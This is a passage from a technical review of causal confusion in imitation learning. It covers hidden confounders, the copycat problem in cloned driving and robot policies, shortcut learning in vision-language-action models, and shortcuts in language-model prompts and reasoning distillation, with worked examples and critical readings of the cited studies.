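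### When the learner mistakes its own guess for the expert's

A hidden fact that stays the same throughout an episode is less of an obstacle, because the learner may be able to work it out. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) describes a game with five levers, one of which is correct for the whole episode. After each pull, the player gets a signal that the lever was right or wrong, but the signal is sometimes false. The expert knows which lever is correct and nearly always pulls it. The learner doesn't know, but it could find out by trying all the levers and keeping track of the signals.

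A cloned policy often treats its own choices as though the expert had made them, as the learner does in the game with the prize and the frog.

Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 95 per cent of the time and each of the others 1.25 per cent of the time, and that 30 per cent of the signals are false. The clone starts with a random pull of lever 1, and the signal says "wrong". If the expert had made that pull, the probability that lever 1 is correct would be

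(0.95 × 0.3) / (0.95 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.0125 × 0.7) = 0.89.

The clone made the pull at random, so the expert's habits are irrelevant, and the probability is really

0.3 / (0.3 + 4 × 0.7) = 0.10.

The clone will therefore probably pull lever 1 again, and will count the second pull as further evidence. With these numbers, even an unbroken run of "wrong" signals would only make it more confident. In one of Swamy and colleagues' games, the clone still succeeded only a fifth of the time after 2,000 pulls, which is no better than chance. Learners that calculated the second kind of probability matched the expert whenever the signals carried any information.

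A less reliable expert made the clone succeed in a wider range of games. When the expert makes more mistakes, each pull is weaker evidence about the correct lever, so the signals have more influence. The recordings also contain more examples of what to do after a mistake.

Swamy and colleagues found a similar effect in simulated running tasks in which the expert knew the target speed and the learner did not. Recent history could have helped the learner infer that speed, but a clone that received the last five steps did worse than one that received only the current step. Learners trained with DAgger showed no such sharp decline. The clone learned only from histories of the expert's actions but has to act on histories of its own. The hidden speed therefore harms the clone through covariate shift, so the two explanations are compatible in this case.

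### Wind in the recordings

Sometimes neither the expert nor the learner can see the cause. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, consider a pilot who flies a small drone in a steady wind. The drone's recorded movements combine the pilot's commands with the push of the wind. If a gust lasts for a while, it affects both where the drone is now and how it moves next, so the two are correlated for a reason unrelated to the pilot.

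An invented example shows how much this can matter. Let s be the drone's distance in metres to the right of its intended line. Every second the pilot corrects half of this distance. Each gust u pushes the drone for two seconds in a row, and the gusts are independent of each other, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The recorded movement and the next position are then

a(t) = −0.5 s(t) + u(t) + u(t − 1),

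s(t + 1) = s(t) + a(t).

The gust u(t − 1) has already pushed the drone to its present position and is still pushing. In the long run s has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the gusts now acting on the drone. A linear policy fitted to unlimited recordings therefore has a slope of

−0.5 + 1/4 = −0.25.

The clone corrects only a quarter of the distance each second. Its mean squared error on held-out recordings is 1.75, compared with 2 for the pilot's own rule, so the clone scores better on the usual check. When the clone flies in the same kind of wind, the variance of s doubles to 8, and the drone typically strays about 40 per cent further from its line than it did with the pilot.

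Swamy and colleagues propose correcting this mistake with what economists call an instrument, a quantity that affects the learner's input but is unrelated to the hidden cause. In the example, the drone's position one second earlier can serve as the instrument, because it helps determine the present position but came before both gusts now pushing the drone. Dividing its covariance with the present movement by its covariance with the present position gives −1.5 / 3 = −0.5, which is the pilot's rule.

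Swamy and colleagues added lasting noise to simulated control tasks, and two algorithms based on this idea outperformed cloning on them. The idea also provides a test for hidden noise, because a large difference between the cloned and corrected policies suggests it is present, given enough data. But if the gusts last longer, the instrument has to come from further back in time, where it predicts the present position less well, and the estimate becomes less reliable.

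### What turns on the dispute

Swamy and colleagues agree with Spencer and colleagues about the original experiments, which contained no hidden confounder. Their view seems right by definition. The causal description is still useful because it helps engineers look for features that depend on the policy's own past actions. The mask search also removed the harmful input, whatever the fault is called.

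The diagnosis matters more when someone has to decide what data to collect next. If the learner has all the relevant inputs, it makes sense to collect more recordings, especially of rare situations and recoveries, and to use a network that can represent the expert's rule. If the expert relied on a tail light that the camera missed, more recordings of the same kind won't help, and the money should go toward another sensor. If hidden noise persists over time, the remedy is an instrument or direct records of the pilot's commands.

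Poor rollouts with a low held-out error can occur in any of these situations, so they do not show which one is responsible. In the Grand Theft Auto experiment, for example, the expert was the game's own navigation system, which may have used information that the networks did not receive. The table also does not show whether the network that received the history would have performed well with more frames.

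Recent work tends to treat the different kinds of confounding together. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) addresses both facts that only the expert can see and noise that nobody can see. Its algorithm uses the history of each run as an instrument, and it outperformed earlier causal methods on simulated control tasks. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) is a further paper on the subject and cites both Spencer and colleagues and the work on hidden confounders.

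Guo and colleagues are less optimistic about the whole family of problems. They observe that each known form has needed either its own remedy or the burdensome one of asking an expert during rollouts, and that nobody has shown that a remedy for one form works for another. They also describe a new form, which arises in a system where a large pretrained model controls a robot and a human operator takes over when the robot is about to fail. A small network learns from these takeovers to correct the large model. Its training target is the operator's action minus the action the large model would have taken.

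If the small network receives the intended action as an input, it can cancel that part of its training target exactly. Guo and colleagues prove that the remaining problem is the same as cloning the operator's entire action. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the large model succeeded in 57.5 per cent of trials on its own, 95 per cent with corrections from the small network, and 40 per cent when the small network also received the intended action.

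Guo and colleagues describe this as a form of causal confusion that no amount of data removes, and write that Spencer and colleagues "denied" the problem. But their own explanation is closer to Spencer's than this suggests. The proof shows that the small network has to clone the operator, but it doesn't show that cloning must fail. They attribute the failure to a lightweight network trained on only a handful of takeovers, so a larger network with many more takeovers might well have succeeded. For a robot that has to improve within hours, leaving out one input is much more practical.

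## Why do cloned policies repeat the previous action?

De Haan and colleagues gave the learner the expert's previous action as an extra input. A policy that receives several successive pictures can often infer that action from how the picture has changed. It may then learn to repeat the action and respond to little else. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* and consider it the most common form of causal confusion.

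### Right at 99 steps in 100

Their example is a car at a red light. Suppose the driver is already braking when a 100-step recording begins, keeps braking for 60 steps, then accelerates for 40 once the light turns green. The rule "repeat the last action" is wrong only at step 61, so it is 99 per cent accurate. A policy that responds to the light but mistakes red for green in two frames is 98 per cent accurate. Behavioural cloning therefore favours the rule that ignores the light, and so would a check on held-out recordings of the same kind.

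In a rollout, the rule repeats the policy's own last action instead of the driver's. The car starts with the brake on, so it brakes at every step and never moves. In the recording, the driver switched to the accelerator at step 61, so the rule was right again from step 62. A longer wait at the light would raise the rule's accuracy on the recording. If the driver had braked for 960 steps before accelerating for 40, it would be 99.9 per cent.

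Wen and colleagues expect a policy to repeat the previous action when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the learner can recover past actions from the observation history. The traffic-light recording meets the first condition because the driver changes action only once. It meets the second if the policy receives at least two successive pictures, which show whether the car is moving. A policy that receives one picture at a time can't copy the previous action this way, but it also can't tell how fast the other cars are going.

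### Circling trucks and cars that will not start

LeCun, Muller and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2005, long before it had a name. *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning* describes a 50-centimetre truck that learned to steer around obstacles from 95,000 pairs of images from its two cameras. They gave the network only the current pair. Earlier images would have helped it detect nearby obstacles, but would also have revealed how sharply the truck was turning. Because the human driver's steering changed slowly, the current rate of turn predicted the next steering angle very well. LeCun and colleagues expected a network with several frames to learn to predict the steering angle from the rate of turn, in which case the robot "would simply turn in circles".

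They argued this without testing it, but the truck they built shows that held-out error can also make a network look worse than it is. When they sorted steering angles into left, straight and right, the network disagreed with the driver in 35.8 per cent of test frames. It still steered around nearly all the obstacles, partly because going left or right often worked equally well.

*ChauffeurNet* (2018) describes a network that learned to drive well enough to control a real car. During training, its designers randomly removed the car's past motion from the input so that the network could not always rely on it.

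A policy can have much the same problem even if it doesn't see any history. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained networks that received one image and the car's current speed. In recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays still for the next moment. In the traffic-light example, the speed is zero for the first 61 steps, and the driver brakes in 60 of them. A network that learns this pattern stops too often and has difficulty starting again, which Codevilla and colleagues called the inertia problem.

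Without the speed as an input, the network could not judge whether to speed up or slow down, so the researchers kept it and also trained the part of the network that processes images to estimate the speed. That part then had to learn visual signs of how fast a car should be going, such as a clear road or a traffic light, and the network could depend less on the speedometer. The researchers also found that adding more recordings stopped helping after a point and could make driving worse in unfamiliar surroundings. Most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, so extra hours mainly add more examples of these.

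### How predictable is a clone?

To test their explanation, Wen and colleagues cloned experts in six simulated tasks in which a robot has to run, hop, walk or reach. They removed speeds and forces from the observations, so each clone saw only the joint positions from the last two observations. They then trained a small network to predict a robot's next action from its previous nine actions alone. If a clone mostly repeats itself, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's.

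It was easier in all six tasks. In Hopper, the mean squared error was 0.00860 on the expert's runs and 0.00107 on the clone's, about an eighth as much. The error on the clone's runs was about a third of the error on the expert's in HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and less than a thirtieth in Humanoid. Some HalfCheetah clones never started to move. A clone in Walker2d, a two-legged walker, fell because it kept its right knee straight when it should have bent it.

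Clones whose actions were more predictable relative to their experts' also tended to earn less reward. That comparison covers only six tasks, and failure could partly explain the predictability, since a robot that has fallen over may well produce monotonous actions whatever made it fall. The knee example is better evidence because the repetition came before the fall.

### Removing only the harmful information

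Wen and colleagues wanted to prevent copying without giving up the observation history. In their network, an encoder turns the observations into a list of numbers, called features. A decoder uses these features to predict the next action, and an adversary uses them to predict the previous action. Training adjusts the encoder so that the decoder's predictions are accurate and the adversary's are not.

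An adversary that received only the features would force the encoder to hide information that the decoder needs. In the traffic-light recording, the colour of the light is enough to guess the previous action correctly at 99 steps out of 100, because the driver was nearly always already doing what the light required. To defeat the adversary, the encoder would therefore have to hide the colour.

They therefore also give the adversary the expert's next action, and call it a target-conditioned adversary. It can now guess that the previous action was the same as the next one, which is right at 99 steps whatever the features contain. Knowing the colour of the light doesn't improve on this, so the encoder has no reason to hide it. The adversary can do better only at step 61, where the driver has been braking and is about to accelerate, and for that it needs features that reveal the previous action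 itself. The encoder has to remove only this information, the part that the next action does not share. In symbols, it maximises

H(a(t − 1) | e(t), a(t)),

which is the uncertainty about the previous action that remains for someone who knows the features *e* and the next action.

They also add an information bottleneck, which puts noise into the features and penalises the encoder for every bit it passes on. The table gives average scores, where higher is better.

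| Task | One observation | Two observations | Two, with adversary and bottleneck | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

The second observation helped in five of the six tasks even without the adversary, so a policy can suffer from the copycat problem and still do better than one with no history. Randomly removing the earlier observation, as in *ChauffeurNet*, gave lower scores than plain cloning from two observations in every task except Humanoid.

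In Hopper, the researchers also tried the adversary without the bottleneck. It raised the score from 293 to 683, although the error in predicting the expert's next action rose from 0.89 to 9.48 thousandths. Choosing between the two policies by held-out error would therefore have meant picking the worse one. The researchers also checked whether the adversary had removed the information about the previous action that the next action didn't already provide. A new network given the features and the next action predicted the previous action no better than one given the next action alone.

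The treated clones were less predictable than the untreated ones in every task. In Reacher and Walker2d they were even less predictable than the expert, so the method can overshoot. It also brought no significant improvement when the robots worked from images instead of joint positions.

### Giving more weight to the moments of change

A year later, *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) proposed a simpler remedy that does work with images. It is based on the observation that a copying rule makes nearly all its errors at changepoints, the rare frames in which the expert does something new. If every such error counts as 1, the rule's average error equals the fraction of frames that are changepoints. Training will select the rule over the policy that would perform best whenever that policy's error on the recordings is higher than this fraction. In the traffic-light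 example, changepoints make up 1 per cent of frames, and the policy that responds to the light has an error of 2 per cent.

The remedy is to give changepoints more weight in training. If the frame at step 61 has a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 1, the copying rule's total penalty is 5, and the other policy's is still 2. A small network finds the changepoints by learning to predict the expert's actions from past actions alone. Frames where its error is large get more weight when the real policy is trained. This extra step took less than 15 minutes even on the largest dataset.

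The main test used CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, with heavy traffic and many pedestrians. The table shows the percentage of trips each policy completed, with and without the car's speed as an input.

| Policy | With speed | Without speed |
|---|---|---|
| One image | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| Several images | 33.0 | 25.7 |
| Several images, past randomly removed | 34.0 | 25.3 |
| Several images, adversary | 35.7 | 27.4 |
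| Several images, changepoints weighted | 43.4 | 36.8 |

When the policies received the speed, adding earlier images made driving worse, and weighting the changepoints only restored performance to the level of a single image. The researchers suggest that speed was the main information missing from a single image, so earlier images could add little else. Without the speed, the policies needed the earlier images, and weighting the changepoints raised the success rate by 11 percentage points. The weighting has to be tuned, because some policies could not stay in their lane when changepoints had too much weight. The method could also give high weights to frames in which the expert's action was recorded wrongly.

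Without the speed, the weighted policy had a lower unweighted error than the plain policy, even on the training frames. The plain policy had been trained to minimise exactly that error, so training had settled on the shortcut even though a better solution by the same measure was available. In the dispute about causal confusion, this result fits the view of Spencer and colleagues that stronger optimisation can cure some of these failures.

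### Predicting the change instead of the action

Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, split the network into two streams. A memory stream receives the history and learns to predict the difference between the next action and the previous one. A policy stream receives the current image and the memory stream's features, and predicts the next action. In the traffic-light example, the difference is zero at every step but one, so reporting the previous action does not help the memory stream predict it. Training the policy stream does not change the memory stream, so it cannot lead the memory stream to extract the shortcut from the history.

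This design does not guarantee that the memory stream discards the previous action. When the light turns green, for example, knowing that the car has been braking helps predict the change. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that some of this information can remain, but they found that the previous action was harder to recover from their features than from those of plain cloning or changepoint weighting.

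The researchers tested the policies in the CARLA driving simulator without giving them the car's speed. In heavy traffic, the new policy completed 52 of 100 trips on average, compared with 42 for changepoint weighting, 34 for plain cloning from several images and 13 for cloning from one image. In an unfamiliar town, the new policy completed 26 per cent of trips and plain cloning from several images completed 15 per cent.

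It is less clear that predicting the change caused the improvement. When the researchers trained the memory stream to predict the previous action instead, which ought to encourage copying, the policy still completed 47 trips. Most of the gain over plain cloning may therefore come from separating the two streams. A controller that used only the memory stream, adding its predicted change to the previous action, failed on every trip.

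Chuang and colleagues also took moments when the car was moving and the policy was driving on, and replaced all the earlier images with copies of the current one, as if the car had been standing still. The road ahead was the same, so a policy that responds to the road should have kept going. Plain cloning stopped in 41 per cent of these cases, changepoint weighting in 23 per cent and the two-stream policy in 16 per cent. Because only the history changed, this is more direct evidence of copying than the predictability measure.

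### A correction that cancels its own input

The small network of Guo and colleagues, which learns to correct a large robot model, had a similar shortcut available. Its training target is *h* − *b*, where *h* is the operator's action and *b* is the one the large model intended. Let *x* stand for the camera images and the robot's state, and let *c* be the network's prediction. If the network also receives *b*, its error is

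c(b, x) − (h − b) = [b + c(b, x)] − h.

The right-hand side is the error of a policy that tries to clone the operator by outputting *b* + *c*. Because *b* is an input, the network can add or subtract it, so every clone corresponds to exactly one correction. Guo and colleagues prove that the two learning problems therefore have the same solutions and the same lowest error, whatever the training data.

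Suppose the large model would move a plug 5 millimetres to the right and the operator moves it 2 millimetres. The small network should output the difference, −3. It can get the −5 by reversing the sign of its input, but it has to work out the 2 from the images, which is the whole task that the large model has just failed at. Copying the input is never an error here because the input is part of the answer, whereas a copycat policy repeats an input that only usually matches the answer.

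The theorem does not fully explain why removing the input helps. If the large model's action depended only on images and measurements that the small network also received, a powerful enough network could compute *b* and cancel it as before. A small network can't easily do this, and a penalty on large corrections also favors modest adjustments to the large model's action. So the remedy seems to depend on the network's limits as well as its inputs.

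One solution gives a small network only the length of the step that a large model intends to take, not its direction. On a real robot arm that had to insert three kinds of plug into a power strip, the large model alone succeeded in 3 of 30 attempts. With two hours of human corrections, the combined system succeeded in 16 of 30. Retraining the large model with the same amount of human work raised its result only to 6 of 30.

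The socket test shows that the whole system works, but it doesn't isolate the effect of withholding the intended action from the network. The evidence for that effect comes from the simulated pad-placing task, in which the system did much worse when the network also received the intended action. In many of the failures, the gripper hovered over the target and moved slightly back and forth until time ran out. The pad still covered the target better on average than with the large model alone, so the network had learned something useful.

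### Robots with longer memories

Many robot designers avoid the copycat problem by leaving out the history. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of models that turn images and spoken or written instructions into movements, most of these models respond only to the current moment. Long histories take a lot of computation to process, and policies can pick up misleading cues from them. *Workspace Models* (2026) also lists copycat behaviour among the risks of long histories. But a robot without a memory cannot tell whether it has already completed a step, such as putting sugar in coffee.

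Newer policies may not copy the previous action as older ones did. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, repeated the predictability test using only the single previous action. Older policies that output one best guess were again more predictable than the expert. Diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a sequence of actions, were far less predictable than the expert. To remedy this, they did the opposite of the adversarial method and trained diffusion policies to reproduce their past actions as well as predict future ones. The policies' actions then followed from one another about as closely as the expert's did, and the policies succeeded more often.

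Low predictability rules out simple repetition, but a policy can still rely on other accidental features of the past. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in diffusion policies that had to enter a seven-digit password on buttons that changed places between attempts. The policy had to keep count of its presses. To help, the researchers trained the part of the network that processes images to predict this count. The predictions became more accurate on held-out expert runs, but on the policy's own runs their accuracy fell from 86 to 18 per cent and the success rate from 56 to 19 per cent. The network had presumably learned to infer the count from something that accompanied it only in the expert's runs, such as the steady pace of the presses.

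Sobol Mark and colleagues blame poor coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so demonstrations include very few of those a robot might produce, especially after a mistake. Policies that planned 50 actions at a time handled their own histories better than policies that planned 10, but a large gap remained. In the researchers' method, a model that processes images and text picks out important past moments, such as button presses. The policy receives only those, so an attempt with a few fumbles looks much like a clean one. In four tasks with real robots, this method's success rate was 70 per cent higher than the best alternative's.

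Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, are more optimistic about long histories. They trained nearly 200 policies in simulation, with histories of up to 80 observations. With half the usual amount of data, long histories lowered success in some tasks, but the gap narrowed with more data. In a task that required the robot to push a block to the centre and later return it to its starting place, the policies that failed mostly failed at pushing rather than remembering. Network design also mattered a great deal. One common design often failed badly with long histories, which may explain some of the earlier pessimism.

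More data does not always solve the problem. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) used a simulator to generate fresh demonstrations throughout training, so their policies never had to reuse a limited set. On a basic task with a robot arm, policies that also received the previous 24 observations predicted the demonstrations better but could perform the task worse. Park and Levine leave open whether these policies copied their previous actions or met unfamiliar inputs more often because they received more observations. Either way, even unlimited demonstrations from the same expert mostly contain the kinds of history that expert produces, and a policy that makes different mistakes will soon have a different history.

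## Do large pretrained models avoid the problem?

Pretraining does not always stop a model from copying coincidences in its demonstrations. Most of the policies described so far learned only from demonstrations, while a large pretrained model has already learned from huge numbers of images and sentences. This background might lead it to treat an instruction as important and a camera angle as irrelevant. However, engineers still adapt the model to a new task with a few demonstrations, and it can learn the wrong explanation from the coincidences in them.

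### From pictures and words to movements

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy built on a network that has already learned to relate pictures to text. In the common design, described in *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026), this pretrained network converts camera images and a written instruction into lists of numbers. In some models it also produces the robot's actions, while in others a second network, called an action expert, computes them from those numbers. One widely used model, π0, combines a pretrained network of two billion parameters with an action expert of 300 million.

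Developers usually train such a model on a large collection of robot recordings first. A user then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on demonstrations of their own task, sometimes as few as 20. Both stages are forms of behavioural cloning in which the instruction is part of the observation.

The instruction is supposed to determine which task the robot performs. But if every demonstration in one kitchen shows the robot washing a cup, the model can predict the robot's actions from a picture of the kitchen alone. The words "wash the cup" then add no information, so the model can fit the demonstrations without using them.

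### A million recordings with little in common

Open X-Embodiment is a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examines why models trained on it still perform poorly in new situations. In one simulated scene, three such models kept picking up a can of Coke when told to put a spoon on a towel. The collection contains both tasks, but in different datasets.

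The researchers examined a selection of 27 of these datasets. They used pretrained networks to convert the first image of each recording into a point, so that similar images lie close together. They then defined a dataset's diversity as

1 / average of exp(−t d²),

where d is the distance between two images from the dataset and t sets how close two images must be to count as similar. If all the images are identical, the diversity is 1. With t = 20, two images 0.1 apart add 0.82 to the sum behind the average, but two images 0.5 apart add only 0.007. Applying the same formula to pairs of images from different datasets gives the disparity between the datasets.

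Every robot dataset was much less diverse than the datasets used to train image models. Even DROID, a recent robot dataset designed for variety, was several orders of magnitude less diverse. The robot datasets also had little in common, with only 165 of 182,158 tasks appearing in more than one dataset. Most datasets had fewer than ten tasks. In one dataset, people's activity changed the background at about the times the robot changed tasks, so the background predicted the task.

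A short calculation shows why this structure encourages shortcuts. Let *u* be something that matters, such as the task, and *v* something that does not, such as the camera position. Suppose that two equally large datasets have no tasks or camera positions in common, and that *u* and *v* are independent within each. In the combined data, Xing and colleagues measure the link between them by

2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4).

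H is the uncertainty about a variable in bits, I is the information in bits that one variable gives about the other, and C is the sum of the uncertainties about *u* and *v* within each of the two datasets. With one task and one camera position in each dataset, C is 0 and the measure is 1, so the camera position fully identifies the task. With four equally common tasks and four equally common camera positions in each dataset, C is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3.

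The camera position still shows which dataset a recording comes from, but four tasks are now possible for each position. A policy that ignored the instruction would pick the right task only a quarter of the time, so training would favour using the instruction.

Xing and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the measure, which falls as the datasets share more tasks and camera positions. Their proof relies on an unstated assumption that each shared task or camera position is equally common in both datasets. Suppose that 90 per cent of the recordings in one dataset show the spoon task and 90 per cent use the left camera, while both figures are 10 per cent in the other dataset. The datasets share every task and camera position, so the formula gives a limit of 0, but the true value is 0.32, because 82 per cent of the left-camera recordings in the combined data show the spoon task. Sharing tasks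 and camera positions therefore helps most when each is about equally common in both datasets.

The models may have relied more on images than on instructions partly because of scale. Instructions from different datasets are similar, since most ask the robot to pick up, place, open or close something, but the images differ greatly. Xing and colleagues show that in a simple linear model, the weights that change most early in training are those for the features that vary most. Scale mattered in the same way in the example of the cup and the bowl.

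### Swapping the cameras

The researchers tested these ideas in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The arm had to put a bowl on a plate, and the bowl started in a different place in each task. They divided the tasks into two groups and recorded each group from its own range of camera positions. After training, they swapped the two groups' camera positions. People watched the videos and gave a score of 1 if the robot clearly attempted a task from the wrong group, 0.5 if its behaviour was unclear, and 0 if it attempted the right one.

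All three policies they tested relied entirely on the camera position when there was little variety within the groups or a large gap between their camera positions. One of them, π0, had already trained on a large collection of robot data. Spreading out the camera positions within each group reduced the fault, and so did moving the two groups' ranges closer together. Adding starting positions for the bowl helped the two policies that received instructions, but not the one that worked from images alone. As conditions improved, the policies first stopped attempting the wrong task and only later could complete the right one. The researchers chose settings around this transition, so the results do not show how common the fault is in ordinary data.

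More variety sometimes made performance worse. When the researchers increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own, each position identified a single task, and one policy's success rate with swapped cameras fell to zero.

Xing and colleagues also fine-tuned π0 on a real robot arm. The left camera filmed 20 demonstrations in which the arm put a bag of tissues on a plate, and the right camera filmed another 20 in which it put a bag of snacks there. Both bags were always on the tabletop. The table shows the results with the cameras swapped.

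| Fine-tuning data | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object, filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With computer-generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

The demonstrations with the third object never showed the tissues from the right or the snacks from the left. They helped because each camera now showed two tasks, so the view alone no longer determined what to do. They also gave the model more recordings to learn from, which could explain part of the gain. But the generated views also reduced the fault, and they required no new demonstrations. Each condition had only ten trials, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

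In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated the swapped-camera test with their own model. Before they applied any remedy, the model never completed the right task, and its shortcut score was 0.73. They also report that a model called OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 95 per cent of ordinary LIBERO trials, 94 per cent with a different background and only 10 per cent with a different camera position. That drop is weaker evidence of a shortcut than a robot attempting the wrong task, because the model may have misjudged distances from an unfamiliar angle.

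### Robots that ignore the instruction

A more direct test keeps the scene the same and changes the instructions. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Vision Overrides Language* with three models fine-tuned on LIBERO. They first removed the instructions, then gave the models new ones that the robot could carry out in the same scenes, such as picking up an object that had previously been part of the background. The table shows average success rates. The last two columns show how often the models completed the new task and how often they instead completed the one they had trained on.

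| Model | Usual instruction | No instruction | New instruction: new task | New instruction: old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

If a robot has only ever performed one task in a scene, repeating it without an instruction is reasonable, so the results without an instruction do not by themselves show a serious flaw. The models also used the instruction when the scene did not determine the task. In one group of LIBERO tasks, the scene is always the same and only the goal changes, and removing the instruction reduced success to 10 per cent or less for all three models.

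The results with new instructions are more serious. Lack of skill might explain why the models failed the new tasks that involved objects absent from the fine-tuning data, but it does not explain why they completed a task nobody had requested. π0 performed the old task more often when told to do something else than when given no instruction. An empty instruction may be unfamiliar enough to disrupt the model, in which case testing without an instruction understates how much the model relies on the scene.

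Fang and colleagues then removed the object from the old task. Average success on the new instructions doubled from 20 to 40 per cent in the group of tasks they tested. The old object had evidently been drawing the robot away from the right one, although most attempts still failed without it.

### Chance patterns in a prompt

Language models learn from examples in two ways. A user can put a few worked examples in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. These examples affect only the current conversation and leave the model's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model to predict an expert's text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This is behavioural cloning, with the text so far as the observation and the next token as the action.

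A prompt with few examples is likely to contain misleading patterns, as the first few parcels in the warehouse did. Suppose a shop owner shows a model four customer messages labelled "urgent" or "routine" and asks it to label a fifth. An irrelevant feature, such as a greeting or an exclamation mark, can easily match all four labels by chance.

The model has an advantage over the learner in the warehouse because it learned during pretraining how people use the word "urgent". It can therefore favour a message about a burst pipe over one that happens to begin with "Hello". If the owner had labelled the messages "A" and "B", the model would not have had this advantage.

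In 2023 Tang, Kong, Huang and Xue tested language models on prompts in which superficial cues went with particular labels. The researchers called the models "lazy learners" because the models tended to use these cues, and found that larger models used them more. One possible reason is that larger models are better at picking up any pattern in a prompt, including a misleading one.

Newer models that write out their reasoning can copy an example's reasoning as well as its label. *From Harm to Help* (2025), a study of why worked examples sometimes make such models perform worse, finds that when an example shares a lot of wording with the question, a model often treats the two as equivalent and copies the example's steps or even its conclusion. In one case, both problems involved the digits 1 to 8. The example split the digits into two groups that each added up to about 18, to make two numbers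 as close as possible. The question was about divisibility by 22, but the model reused the split and concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18.

This case is less clear-cut than the paper suggests. If the number uses each digit once, the digits add up to 36, and a number divisible by 11 must then have 18 in the odd positions and 18 in the even ones. The copied step would be correct, but for a different reason. Someone who checked only that step would find nothing wrong, so the copying would be hard to notice. The copied method also doesn't ensure that the number ends in an even digit, which is necessary for divisibility by 22.

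### Copying an expert's reasoning

Developers often teach a language model to reason by fine-tuning it on the written reasoning of a stronger one, a process called distillation. Each of these reasoning traces is a demonstration that contains calculations, but also dead ends, checks and phrases such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". A model trained on them could learn to check its work, or merely to write as if it were checking.

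Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested this by damaging the traces. Their student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Training it on 17,000 good traces raised its score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, from 16.7 to 56.7 per cent. For the main experiments, they damaged a set of 4,618 correct mathematics traces in different ways and trained a separate copy of the student on each version. The table gives average scores over four mathematics tests.

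| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| No traces | 54.2 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Phrases such as "Wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, solution kept | 49.5 |
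| All reasoning steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

(The paper gives 56.7 as the average without traces, but the four scores it lists average 54.2.)

Li and colleagues conclude that students learn from the structure of the reasoning, and that the content of individual steps matters little. The first claim has good support. Shuffling the steps removed most of the benefit of training, even though every step was still present and about the right problem. Replacing the steps with sensible ones from other problems made the student perform worse than it did without training.

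The second half is too strong. A trace that ends in a wrong answer can still contain many correct steps. The random digits were also less damaging than they look. If 70 per cent of digits are replaced at random, the correct digit still appears about 37 per cent of the time, because some replacements happen to be correct, and each wrong digit appears about 7 per cent of the time. A student that learned these proportions would still favour the correct digit. When every digit is random, each appears 10 per cent of the time and the student can't learn which is correct, which would explain why the score collapsed. The experiment therefore shows that students tolerate noise in the content, not that they can learn without correct content. Small differences in the table also mean little, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points to the score.

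The damaged traces also taught the student a superfluous action. After training on shuffled steps, it began over 92 per cent of its answers with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. A student trained on traces with two thirds of the steps deleted used such phrases 45 times as often as before training and wrote answers nine times as long, but scored no better. Students trained without the phrases kept most of the benefit of training. The phrases accompany useful checking in the expert's traces, but a student can write them without checking anything.

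Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, built artificial traces that copied the style of successful reasoning. Student models trained on these did about as well as those trained on real traces, and performance rose even when the artificial traces led to wrong answers. Lippmann and Yang conclude that distilled reasoning relies heavily on surface patterns. Their artificial traces copied both the structure and the vocabulary of the originals, but removing the typical phrases did little harm in Li and colleagues' experiments, so the structure probably accounts for more of the benefit.

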